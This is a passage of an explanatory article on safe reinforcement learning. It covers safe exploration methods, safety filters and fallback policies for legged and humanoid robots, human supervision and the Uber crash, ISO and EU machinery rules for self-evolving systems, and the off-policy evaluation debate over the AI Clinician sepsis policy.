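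Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm makes this link by assuming that the true constraint belongs to a known family of functions. After each action, it discards the functions that fit the feedback too poorly. It then chooses only among actions that are safe under every remaining function, so the set of permitted actions can grow as evidence accumulates. The method can work only if safe actions are informative enough. Sridharan and Yoo also show that if performing well and learning about the constraint remain in severe enough conflict, no safe algorithm can bring its average shortfall down to zero in the long run.

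SOOPER and SBSRL use smoothness assumptions to link familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. The initial knowledge can come from a simulator or recorded data, but someone must be able to say how far reality could differ from it. The fallback policy is also unvalidated until someone has evidence that it is safe on the real system. If the engineer wrongly believes the fallback is safe, the switching rule switches to an unsafe policy when the car is already at risk.

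### Actions that cannot be undone

Many exploration methods assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. Technically, they assume the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that most physical systems would break before such methods had explored them properly. A robot helicopter that has crashed can't take off again by itself. A human beginner therefore starts by hovering so low that the helicopter would still land safely if the pilot switched it off.

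Moldovan and Abbeel turn this caution into a requirement. They call an exploration policy safe if, whenever someone ends the experiment, a return policy can bring the agent back to its starting point with at least a chosen probability. They treat the moment of recall as random, so the agent needs a way back throughout the experiment.

The agent doesn't know which possible world it is in, so it has to rely on the same return policy in each. Suppose a rover enters a crater whose only exit is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a wrong turn is fatal. A way out certainly exists, but the rover has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

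Averaging the possible worlds into one model can hide this kind of danger. Suppose the soil in the crater is equally likely to be firm, so that the rover can always climb out, or loose, so that it never can. In the average model, each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, so the chance of getting out within ten attempts is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The true chance is 50%, because all ten attempts fail if the soil is loose.

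Vignola and colleagues risked a similar error in their main pendulum and pole tests. They redrew the uncertain part of the model at every step, which is like letting the soil change from firm to loose between attempts. Their theorem doesn't cover this shortcut. But in a separate test they kept each sampled model fixed throughout training, as the theorem requires, and again observed no violations.

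Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, in general, even deciding whether a sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their practical method uses the average model but subtracts a correction wherever the agent is uncertain. It may reject some safe policies, but every policy it accepts meets the safety requirement if the agent's beliefs about the possible worlds are sound. SOOPER's uncertainty penalty follows the same principle. Moldovan and Abbeel's method explored better than standard methods that ignored safety in simulations, including one of Martian terrain.

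SOOPER and SBSRL account for irreversible harm only through the cost function. Both also learn in separate episodes, and someone returns the car to the start after each one. A model car that gets stuck against a tyre loses only one run, but a wrecked helicopter can't be reset for another. Both research groups name learning without resets as an open problem.

A limit on average cost permits a small risk in each episode, and for such systems that risk adds up. Suppose a crash that destroys the vehicle has a cost of 1,000 and the limit is 10. A policy with no other costs may then crash in 1% of episodes. Over 75 episodes, as in Vignola and colleagues' test on the car, the probability of at least one crash is 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or about 53%, even though the expected cost of every episode meets the limit.

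## Walking robots, safety filters and the rules for machinery

A walking robot in trouble often can't brake and wait as a model car can, because stopping in mid-stride may make it fall. It also collapses if somebody cuts the power. Training one on real hardware therefore requires more than a way to slow down cautiously. In 2022, researchers at Google reported that a four-legged robot had learned three new skills on hardware, with a fallback policy to steady it when it began to topple.

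### A four-legged robot trained on hardware

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a Unitree A1, a legged robot that weighs 12.7 kg. The learned policy chose features of the gait, such as how often the legs step and where the feet land, and a conventional controller turned these choices into motor torques. Even a random policy therefore acted through a controller designed for walking.

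The fallback policy took over whenever the robot entered a state that the researchers considered close to a fall but still recoverable. For the A1, this meant that its body was lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm, was tilted by more than about 15 degrees, or was moving sideways or rolling too fast. The researchers tuned these thresholds by running a random policy on the real robot until they found values that prevented falls.

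In simulation, the fallback handed control back only once a simplified model predicted that the learning policy would stay out of danger for a given number of steps. In a simulated task with 13,600 training episodes, the robot fell 551 times without this check, 335 times with a ten-step (0.16-second) check, and 204 times with a twenty-step check. The check took too much computing on the real robot, so the researchers switched it off and let the fallback run for one second each time it took over.

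| Task | Training time on hardware | Falls | Share of steps under the fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking efficiently | 45 minutes | 0 | 20% at first, almost 0% at the end | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Walking with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first batch | Feet 40.9% closer together |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end | Up to four jumps on two legs, compared with two before |

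The times add up to 102 minutes, although the paper's abstract gives 115. The paper reports "less than five falls" in the balancing task. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022), a post by the lead author on Google's research blog, gives the exact number. It also says that the robot managed one jump before this training, not two. The balancing policy had already trained in simulation, while the other two policies started from scratch on the robot.

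The fallback made this training practical. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not test most of the competing methods on hardware because the robot could not complete ten episodes under them without falling. One competing method with its own fallback also avoided falls at the start of the task that required keeping the feet close together, but its fallback controlled the robot for 75.6% of the steps, which left little time for learning.

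In the blog post, Yang describes the goal as a robot that never falls during learning, whatever the learning policy does. In the balancing task, the robot fell once every seven minutes on average. The other two tasks had 74 minutes without a fall, but by the bound for failure-free tests, the rate could still have been as high as 2.4 falls an hour. Assuming linear dynamics, the paper's theorem limits how much an inaccurate model can worsen the robot's tracking of a target motion, but it doesn't limit falls.

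### Control barrier functions

A safety filter can intervene more gently than a fallback policy, which completely replaces the learning policy for a while. The filter can change a single action as little as necessary. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, h(x), which measures how far the state x is from danger. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states.

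*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the version for a robot that acts in separate time steps. The filter permits an action only if

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_k)$$

where k counts the steps and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. In words, the robot may use up at most a share α of its remaining safety margin in one step. If the policy proposes an action u_RL that breaks this rule, the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies it:

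$$u^*=\arg\min_u \|u-u_{RL}\|^2\quad\text{subject to the condition above}$$

Suppose h is the distance to a wall, the robot is 1 metre away, α is 0.1 and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The next distance must be at least 0.9 metres, so the robot may move at most 0.1 metres towards the wall in that step, a speed of 1 metre per second. At half a metre from the wall, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. Even if the policy keeps steering it towards the wall from 1 metre, the robot will still be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, metres away after one second and will never reach the wall.

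The filter leaves harmless parts of an action unchanged. If the policy commands 3 metres per second towards the wall and 1 metre per second along it, the filter reduces the first speed to 1 metre per second and keeps the second. If the policy commands only 0.8 metres per second towards the wall, the filter does not change that speed.

A higher α gives the agent more freedom but requires harder braking. With α = 0.5, the robot may approach at 5 metres per second from 1 metre away. One step later, it is half a metre away and may move at only 2.5 metres per second. Slowing that much in a tenth of a second requires a deceleration of 25 metres per second squared, more than twice the acceleration of gravity, and few robots' feet or wheels have enough grip for that. With α = 0.1, the required deceleration from the same distance is 1 metre per second squared.

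The distance to a wall is therefore a valid barrier function only if the robot can always slow down as fast as the rule requires. In general, the designer must show that every state classified as safe has at least one permitted action. This is easy for a point on a map but hard for a robot with limited motors. One remedy is to count a state as safe only if some backup policy could keep the robot safe from there within its motors' limits. Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, build a filter this way and train an additional backup policy to enlarge the region it permits. They report no safety violations during training, but they demonstrate the method on an inverted pendulum, which is far simpler than a legged robot.

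### A humanoid that trained with a filter and ran without one

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used a barrier function to train the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They were concerned that a policy that always has a filter may never learn to avoid danger by itself. So during training, the filter corrects each unsafe action before the simulated robot executes it, and the policy loses reward for proposing that action.

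They first tested the two parts separately in a simple simulation, where a point has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Training method | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

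The policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it. Without the filter, it did worse than a policy that had never had one. The combined method avoided most of this problem, but removing its filter still raised the number of failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000.

The penalty seems to account for most of the safe behavior the policy retained without the filter. In that setting, the combined method had only 8 fewer failures per 1,000 than the penalty alone, which could easily be due to chance. The gap grew to 41 per 1,000 when random disturbances were added to the point's motion. The filter's clearer benefit came during training, when it prevented the violations that occurred with the penalty alone.

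The humanoid did all its exploration in a simulator with 4,096 copies of the robot. The researchers transferred the finished policy to the real G1, which did no further learning and had no safety filter. It walked around obstacles even when its commands would have steered it into them. It also climbed stairs with 30 cm risers. With a policy trained without the barrier function, the robot caught its foot on the stairs and stumbled.

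Yang, Werner and colleagues left the filter out on hardware because noisy estimates of the robot's position make a filter hard to use there and humanoids have limited computing power. These are reasonable engineering grounds, but in the hardware runs nothing would have enforced the distance the policy had learned to keep if the policy made a mistake. The paper describes individual runs and gives no failure rate for the real robot. Given the navigation results, an engineer who can run a reliable filter on the robot has good reason to keep it.

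The paper's theorem covers a much simpler system, a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. It shows that a filter designed for continuous motion still nearly works when a simulator advances in small time steps, and that the error shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. A humanoid has joints, momentum and feet that slip, so the theorem alone can't prove that it will stay safe.

### Zero violations in simulation

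A safety filter need not hold back learning, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2026). Engineers often worry that it will, because the agent can't explore freely. The paper's authors require the probability of failure to be exactly zero, which is much stricter than a limit d on expected cost, and they assume a perfect filter. Such a filter starts from the largest set of states in which the agent can avoid failure forever, and changes an action only if that action could take the agent out of this set.

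With a perfect filter, every policy the agent tries during training is safe, however bad it is. Under the same theorem, a learning algorithm that finds the best policy in ordinary problems will, with the filter in place, find a policy as good as the best safe one. This is because the filter blocks only unsafe actions, which the best safe policy would never take. The result applies to the policy and filter together, so it doesn't conflict with the poor performance of Yang, Werner and colleagues' policy after they removed its filter.

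Nobody has a perfect filter for a complex robot, so Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium. In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a walled square. One filter used a neural network to predict whether an action was safe. The other simulated the action, followed by a fallback policy that tried to stop the car safely, and allowed the action only if the simulated car succeeded within a fixed time.

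The filter that simulated each action allowed no violations in either task, across five training runs of 100,000 or 150,000 steps. The neural-network filter allowed some, but fewer than either CPO (the constrained algorithm from Tetteh and Fleming's tests) or a standard algorithm that only ended the episode after each violation. Both filtered versions earned at least as much reward as these alternatives, and the one that simulated each action earned the most in the circling task.

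This is good evidence that a valid filter can protect an agent from its first step onward without making it learn less. But a valid filter was unusually easy to obtain in this test. The car was simulated, so the filter could predict its motion far better than any model could predict a real car's, and stopping was guaranteed to be safe because nothing else in the scene moved. A humanoid robot on a staircase has neither advantage. The researchers had also already trained the fallback policy by reinforcement learning in the simulator, and the count of zero violations doesn't include that earlier phase.

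### Errors from time steps, models and sensors

Even a correct filter can fail in small ways because a digital controller acts only at intervals. ATACOM's developers have measured this effect. ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) is a method that restricts the agent to directions of movement that keep the constraints satisfied, rather than correcting unsafe actions. It works out these directions from the constraints and a model of the robot. In theory, the agent can therefore choose among them at random and still stay within the constraints.

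Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by ATACOM's developers, compares this to moving on the surface of a sphere. A point whose velocity is always tangent to the surface never leaves it. But a controller holds each velocity for a short time, so the point moves in a straight line and leaves the curved surface. On a circle of radius 1 metre, one 10 cm step along the tangent ends 5 mm outside the circle. Ten 1 cm steps, each along a new tangent, end only about 0.5 mm outside. ATACOM adds a correction that pulls the robot back, but the developers state that the violation "cannot be zero due to discretization". A designer can only reduce it, for instance by having the controller act more often.

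In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to play air hockey while staying clear of the table and within its joint limits. Even with an accurate model of the arm, it broke at least one constraint in 0.1% of training episodes. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the control rate of 50 actions a second and to small errors in how the arm followed its commands.

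The violations became more frequent when the model overestimated the arm's maximum speed by 10% to 50%, because ATACOM issued commands the arm could not carry out. The arm moved at its real limit instead, and the resulting motion no longer satisfied the constraints. Underestimating the speed generally led to fewer violations, but the arm hit the puck more slowly and scored less. The delivery robot's owners would face the same trade-off between safety and performance if they were unsure how well its brakes worked on a wet floor.

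Liu and colleagues tested sensing in a simulation where a robot had to reach a target among ten obstacles that moved in circles at up to half its own speed. Over 1,000 episodes, the robot succeeded every time when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities. It succeeded in 93% of episodes when it estimated the velocities from noisy position readings, and in only 55% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. Even with exact velocities, success fell to 90% when the obstacles moved at up to the robot's own speed, because sometimes no available action would avoid all of them. At up to one and a half times its speed, success fell to 87%, because the robot could not always move fast enough to make up for the obstacles' motion.

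In some cases no safe action was left, which can happen with any method that checks only one step at a time. The developers' article gives the example of a prey animal that avoids each predator but ends up surrounded. A crowd could unintentionally trap a delivery robot in the same way. Avoiding such traps requires planning further ahead.

Despite these limits, ATACOM allowed an air-hockey policy to improve substantially on a real arm. The policy scored in 87% of attempts in simulation but only 12% on the arm, because the simulator did not reproduce the puck's movement and the arm's behaviour accurately enough. Liu and colleagues then trained it on the arm for 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours, which raised its success rate to 71%. The largest constraint violation in their periodic evaluations stayed close to zero. This result is stronger evidence about real exploration than the G1's unfiltered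 run, because the agent was learning while the safety method was active. However, the experiment covered only one arm at one table, with known geometry and no people within reach.

### A person with a stop button

Instead of relying on mathematics, a person could watch the robot and stop it when necessary. Research on robot arms that learn with human help gives some support to the claim that this is enough. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained arms to insert memory cards, assemble furniture and fit a timing belt while an operator watched and could take over at any moment with a hand-held controller. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the final policies succeeded in all 100 test trials of each individual task. The researchers also report that training did not damage the delicate computer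 parts.

However, the operator mainly sped up learning. In the memory-card task, a version with 200 recorded demonstrations but no live corrections succeeded in 48% of trials, compared with 100% for the full method. The version without corrections never succeeded at a two-armed task, fitting a part to a car dashboard. Operators intervened often at first, then less as the policy improved, and eventually not at all. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a successor, also combines demonstrations with live human corrections on a real arm.

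Luo and colleagues relied on the low-level controller for protection during contact, and wanted it to be safe enough for the agent to explore with random actions. The controller makes the arm behave like a spring and limits how far its target position can move ahead of its actual position. For example, if the spring's stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and the target can be at most 1 cm ahead, the spring pushes with at most 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. This limit applies even when the operator isn't paying attention.

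A person correcting a robot also needs time to react. In one task, the arm cracks a whip to knock a single block out of a tower. Luo and colleagues judged live corrections impractical there and used 30 recorded demonstrations instead. A walking robot can fall just as quickly. If the A1's legs gave way completely, its body would drop from 25 cm to 10 cm in about 0.17 seconds, less time than most people need to notice and press a button. Pressing it wouldn't help anyway, because cutting the power makes the robot collapse.

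Even when there is enough time, the person may not be watching. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was running driving software under test, not learning by exploration, so the case is evidence about human supervision rather than reinforcement learning.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash, the vehicle's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and failed to predict her path. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a feature meant to prevent braking for false alarms then delayed its response by another second. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

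That left the operator as the last safeguard, and she was looking at her phone. She took hold of the steering wheel a fraction of a second before impact and braked after it. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The Board also blamed how Uber had set up the supervision. Months earlier, the company had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether operators were following the rules. People who monitor a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention, which psychologists call automation complacency. The Board found that Uber had no adequate measures against it.

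A safer policy can make this problem worse, because an operator who has to intervene every few minutes stays alert, while one who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks probably won't. A human supervisor is therefore useful when events unfold slowly, stopping is safe and someone checks that the supervisor is attentive. If the robot is fast or failures are rare, it needs its own protection.

### What the standards and the law require

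The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the place where people work. Both parts start from a risk assessment, so the same arm may need different protection when it holds a sponge than when it holds a blade.

ISO 10218 distinguishes the space a robot could physically reach from a smaller, restricted space that it must not leave. Mechanical stops or control functions that meet set reliability levels can enforce the boundary. The 2025 edition makes these reliability requirements more explicit and includes rules for robots that share a workspace with people, which were previously in a separate document.

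One method in those rules keeps the robot far enough from people that it can always stop in time. Suppose a person may approach at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.4 seconds. In those 0.5 seconds, the person covers 0.8 metres, and the robot covers 0.1 metres while reacting and 0.2 metres while braking. They therefore need to be at least 1.1 metres apart when the robot starts to react, plus allowances for sensor error and for how far a person can reach. The simple barrier function for the wall had no terms for delay, braking or measurement error, and an engineer would have to add them before relying on it near people.

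The standard suits a factory arm better than a robot that has to balance. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, because cutting their power doesn't necessarily make them safe.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the European Union, the binding law is the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected in July 2023 from the original 14 January 2027. The European Commission proposed further changes in May 2025, mainly on digital documents and technical specifications, so manufacturers should work from the current consolidated text.

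The regulation has specific rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
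- Safety systems based on software must be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year.
- Someone must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The manufacturer's risk assessment also has to cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves, so a record of how the robot behaved when it was sold is not enough.

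These rules let a machine explore only within limits that learning can't change. For the delivery robot, the manufacturer might define the movement space as the corridor and lobby, and fix a maximum speed and a minimum distance from people. The policy could then try new routes and steering commands within those limits, but it could not change them, however large the reward. A limit d on average cost would not meet the first rule by itself, because a policy can satisfy it and still leave the permitted space in some episodes. The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories, so it might not cover an experiment like Google's.

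Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machinery themselves. They need an independent body to assess safety components that perform a safety function and have self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. The same applies to such systems built into a machine, but the independent assessment then covers only those systems.

Whether the requirement applies depends on what the learned component does. If a learned policy chooses the delivery robot's route while a conventional system enforces its speed and distance limits, learning alone doesn't trigger the requirement. The requirement does apply if the robot uses a neural network to decide which actions are safe and that network keeps learning. It's less clear whether it applies to a network that was trained before sale and never changes afterwards, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving".

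An assessor also needs evidence that a safety function is reliable. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, sorts these parts into performance levels. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. A failure counts as dangerous if it could leave the safety function unable to work when needed, even if it causes no accident. For example, a stop circuit might no longer stop the robot.

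Showing such a rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure (3/10⁻⁶, using the bound for failure-free tests). One robot running day and night would need about 342 years. A thousand identical robots would need about four months, provided that nobody changed the software and the test conditions matched later use. By comparison, even if Liu and colleagues' arm had run for all its 24 hours without a violation, the upper bound on its violation rate would be one every eight hours.

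Manufacturers therefore supplement testing by calculating the failure rate from component data. They also use duplicate channels and automatic checks so that a single fault doesn't disable the protection. This works well for relays and sensors, which wear out at rates that engineers have measured. A neural network instead makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and component data can't predict how often that will happen in a particular lobby. This is a strong practical reason to let the learned policy choose the robot's movements while a simpler, fixed system enforces their limits.

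## A sepsis treatment policy judged from hospital records

A fixed limit on speed or force can protect people from a learning robot, but intensive care has no equally simple limit for drug doses. The right dose depends on the patient, and too little can kill as well as too much. Researchers who wanted to use reinforcement learning for sepsis therefore trained a policy on old hospital records instead of letting an agent experiment on patients. They then used other records to estimate how well the policy would have done.

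Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors give fluids into a vein to raise the patient's blood pressure. If fluids alone aren't enough, the patient is in septic shock and also needs vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and the right balance between the two treatments is still debated.

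An agent that explored at random would expose patients to absurd treatment. Suppose it chose among five levels of vasopressor, from none to very high, ten times per patient. Whatever their blood pressure, about 89% of patients would get the highest level at least once, and just as many would get none at least once. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) call trial and error on real patients "patently unethical" in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Doctors assign treatments by chance in randomised trials, but only among options they already consider reasonable.

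### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The best-known attempt to learn from records instead is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it using 17,083 intensive care admissions of adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital.

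The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour periods and described each period with 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped periods with similar measurements into 750 states. In each state, the policy could choose among 25 treatments, which combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The model had no separate limit on harm, unlike a constrained Markov decision process.

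The researchers used the records to count how often each treatment in each state led to each other state. If 150 of 200 patients who received the same treatment in one state moved to a particular healthier state, the model's probability for that transition was 75%. The researchers then used an algorithm to find the treatment with the highest expected reward in each state. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could not recommend treatments that clinicians had almost never tried.

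This restriction matters because an agent that learns only from records can't find its errors by trying actions. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained policies on the same database and found that the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. With no data on similar patients who went untreated, the algorithm rated an option that doctors rarely or never chose as possibly better. In a simulator, the agent would have tried that option and corrected the error.

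The researchers trained 500 versions of the AI Clinician, chose one, and tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units in the United States. They estimated the policy's value at 84.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' actual treatment. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17% of the time, compared with 30% under the policy's recommendations. Patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate.

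The estimate is suspiciously good. With rewards of +100 and −100, a value of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients would die, or fewer after accounting for the discounting of later rewards, whereas 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. The policy would have had to halve deaths by changing the doses of two existing treatments, yet the researchers themselves wrote that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

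### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

The researchers got this figure by off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a new policy would perform from data gathered under another one. A common method is importance sampling. It gives each patient's outcome a weight that depends on how closely the treatment matched the new policy:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{clin}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

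Here N is the number of patients and Rₙ is the reward for patient n's outcome. Each factor in the weight wₙ is the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment aₜ that the patient received in state sₜ, divided by the clinicians' probability of choosing it.

Suppose the new policy recommends a single dose in each state, and clinicians chose that dose half the time at each of ten decisions. Each match doubles a record's weight (1/0.5 = 2), and a single departure makes it zero. Only about 1 record in 1,024 (2¹⁰) follows the policy throughout, so about 10 of 10,000 patients count towards the estimate. If two of the ten died, the estimated death rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%.

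Assuming that clinicians agree with the policy half the time is generous. In the AI Clinician's test data, patients received close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time, but close to the recommended amount of fluid only about 36% of the time.

The number of matching records also varies by chance. If 13 patients matched instead of 10 and all survived, the formula would give 13 × 1,024 × 100/10,000, or about 133, on a scale that ends at 100. The AI Clinician's developers therefore used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate on the scale but introduces a bias that shrinks as the data grows.

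They also softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it chose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% equally among the other 24 treatments. Every record then has some weight, but the gain is small. Suppose clinicians gave the recommended treatment half the time and each of five others 10% of the time. A match multiplies a record's weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, while a departure multiplies it by (0.01/24)/0.1, or about 0.004. A record with one departure counts about 1/475 as much as a full match, so the roughly 100 records with exactly one departure would together count for about a fifth of one matching patient.

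Gottesman and colleagues measured the problem on real records, using a policy that recommended a single treatment in each of 750 states. Of the 3,855 patients in their test data, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients were also atypical, staying in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the clinicians' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

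### Causes missing from the records

More records would reduce the noise, but they would not correct for hidden confounding, which occurs when something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. For example, an experienced doctor may notice that a patient looks worse than the measurements suggest and treat that patient more aggressively.

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 patients in the same recorded state. In this example, a vasopressor lowers the risk of death for everyone, but doctors give it mainly to patients who look ill.

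| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 who look stable | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| 500 who look ill | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

The records don't include how patients looked, so importance sampling can use only the bottom row. It estimates a death rate of 25% if everyone gets the drug and 16% if nobody does. The true rates are 17.5% and 25%, so a policy based on these estimates would withhold a drug that saves lives. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can show that a data set includes every such cause. Researchers have to ask clinicians what they base their decisions on and check that the records contain it.

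High-confidence off-policy evaluation, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks like a remedy. It replaces the single estimate of a policy's value with a lower bound that the true value should exceed with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The AI Clinician's developers approximated this bound by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the existing records to see how much the estimate varies. They chose the one with the highest lower bound from the 500 versions.

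Such a bound accounts for chance in which patients were in the data, but every new sample has the same gaps as the original records. With a million patients like those in the table, the bounds would be very close to the wrong death rates. Choosing the best of 500 bounds also favours versions that did well by chance. The test on a second database can correct for that, but not for hidden confounding, because doctors in those hospitals also saw things that nobody recorded.

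### The critics and the replies

Jeter and colleagues noticed that, in the AI Clinician's own evaluation, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions. Importance sampling estimates this policy's score mainly from patients who received neither treatment, and most of them were not very ill. Gottesman and colleagues found the same effect with one of their estimators. Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician benefited similarly, because its score left out difficult cases in which it disagreed with the doctors, while the doctors' score included every death.

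In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers agreed that the no-drug score is misleading but denied that the AI Clinician had the same problem. They argued that a policy that exploited healthy patients would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. This shows that the policy did not simply learn to do nothing, but the short stays that Gottesman and colleagues found suggest that the patients whose treatment matched it may still have been atypical.

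Jeter and colleagues also tried to recreate the AI Clinician with data from 5,366 patients. In one example, their version recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a single patient under a different model. The re-creation also included only patients who had received both treatments, although deciding whether to start a drug is one of the hardest parts of treating sepsis. These objections are fair, and the example is weak evidence about the original system.

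Another criticism of the original model is that it averages patient data over four-hour periods. In that time, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The average may look normal, so the algorithm could learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Jeter and colleagues say that rewarding only survival makes this worse, because the agent gets no credit for restoring blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is coarse, but defended the reward because treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes reduced survival.

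The researchers simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy as evidence that their model was realistic. The model predicted a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. But this only tests the model on the policy that produced its data. The model could still be wrong about a policy that treats patients differently.

The lower death rate among patients whose doses matched the policy is not strong evidence either. Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between actual and recommended doses for a learned policy, a random policy and a no-treatment policy. For all three, deaths were lowest when the gap was near zero. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. Most recommended doses were small compared with the largest doses patients received, so the patients with large gaps were mainly the sickest.

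Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned recommendations can depend on arbitrary choices. They clustered patients into 100 states, trained a policy, and repeated both steps with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

Three of the AI Clinician's five developers co-wrote that paper. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" as a medical device and needed testing on current patients. They also mentioned that they helped write *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, published in January 2019.

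To address the problems they found, Gottesman and colleagues recommend in their earlier paper that researchers record whatever influences treatment, report how many patients the estimate depends on, and have clinicians check each stage of the work, including the states and the reward. They also recommend considering only treatments that clinicians have used often enough, and preferring policies close to current practice. If clinicians already choose the recommended dose 90% of the time at each of ten decisions, about 3,500 of 10,000 records match the policy at all ten, compared with 10 in the earlier example. But a policy so close to current practice has less room to improve on it.

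By this standard, the AI Clinician's restriction on rare treatments was fairly loose. Komorowski and colleagues report that more than 5% of the patients had received the recommended treatment in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where the share was 5% or less. If clinicians chose the recommended treatment 5% of the time, only 1 record in 8,000 would match it at three decisions in a row.

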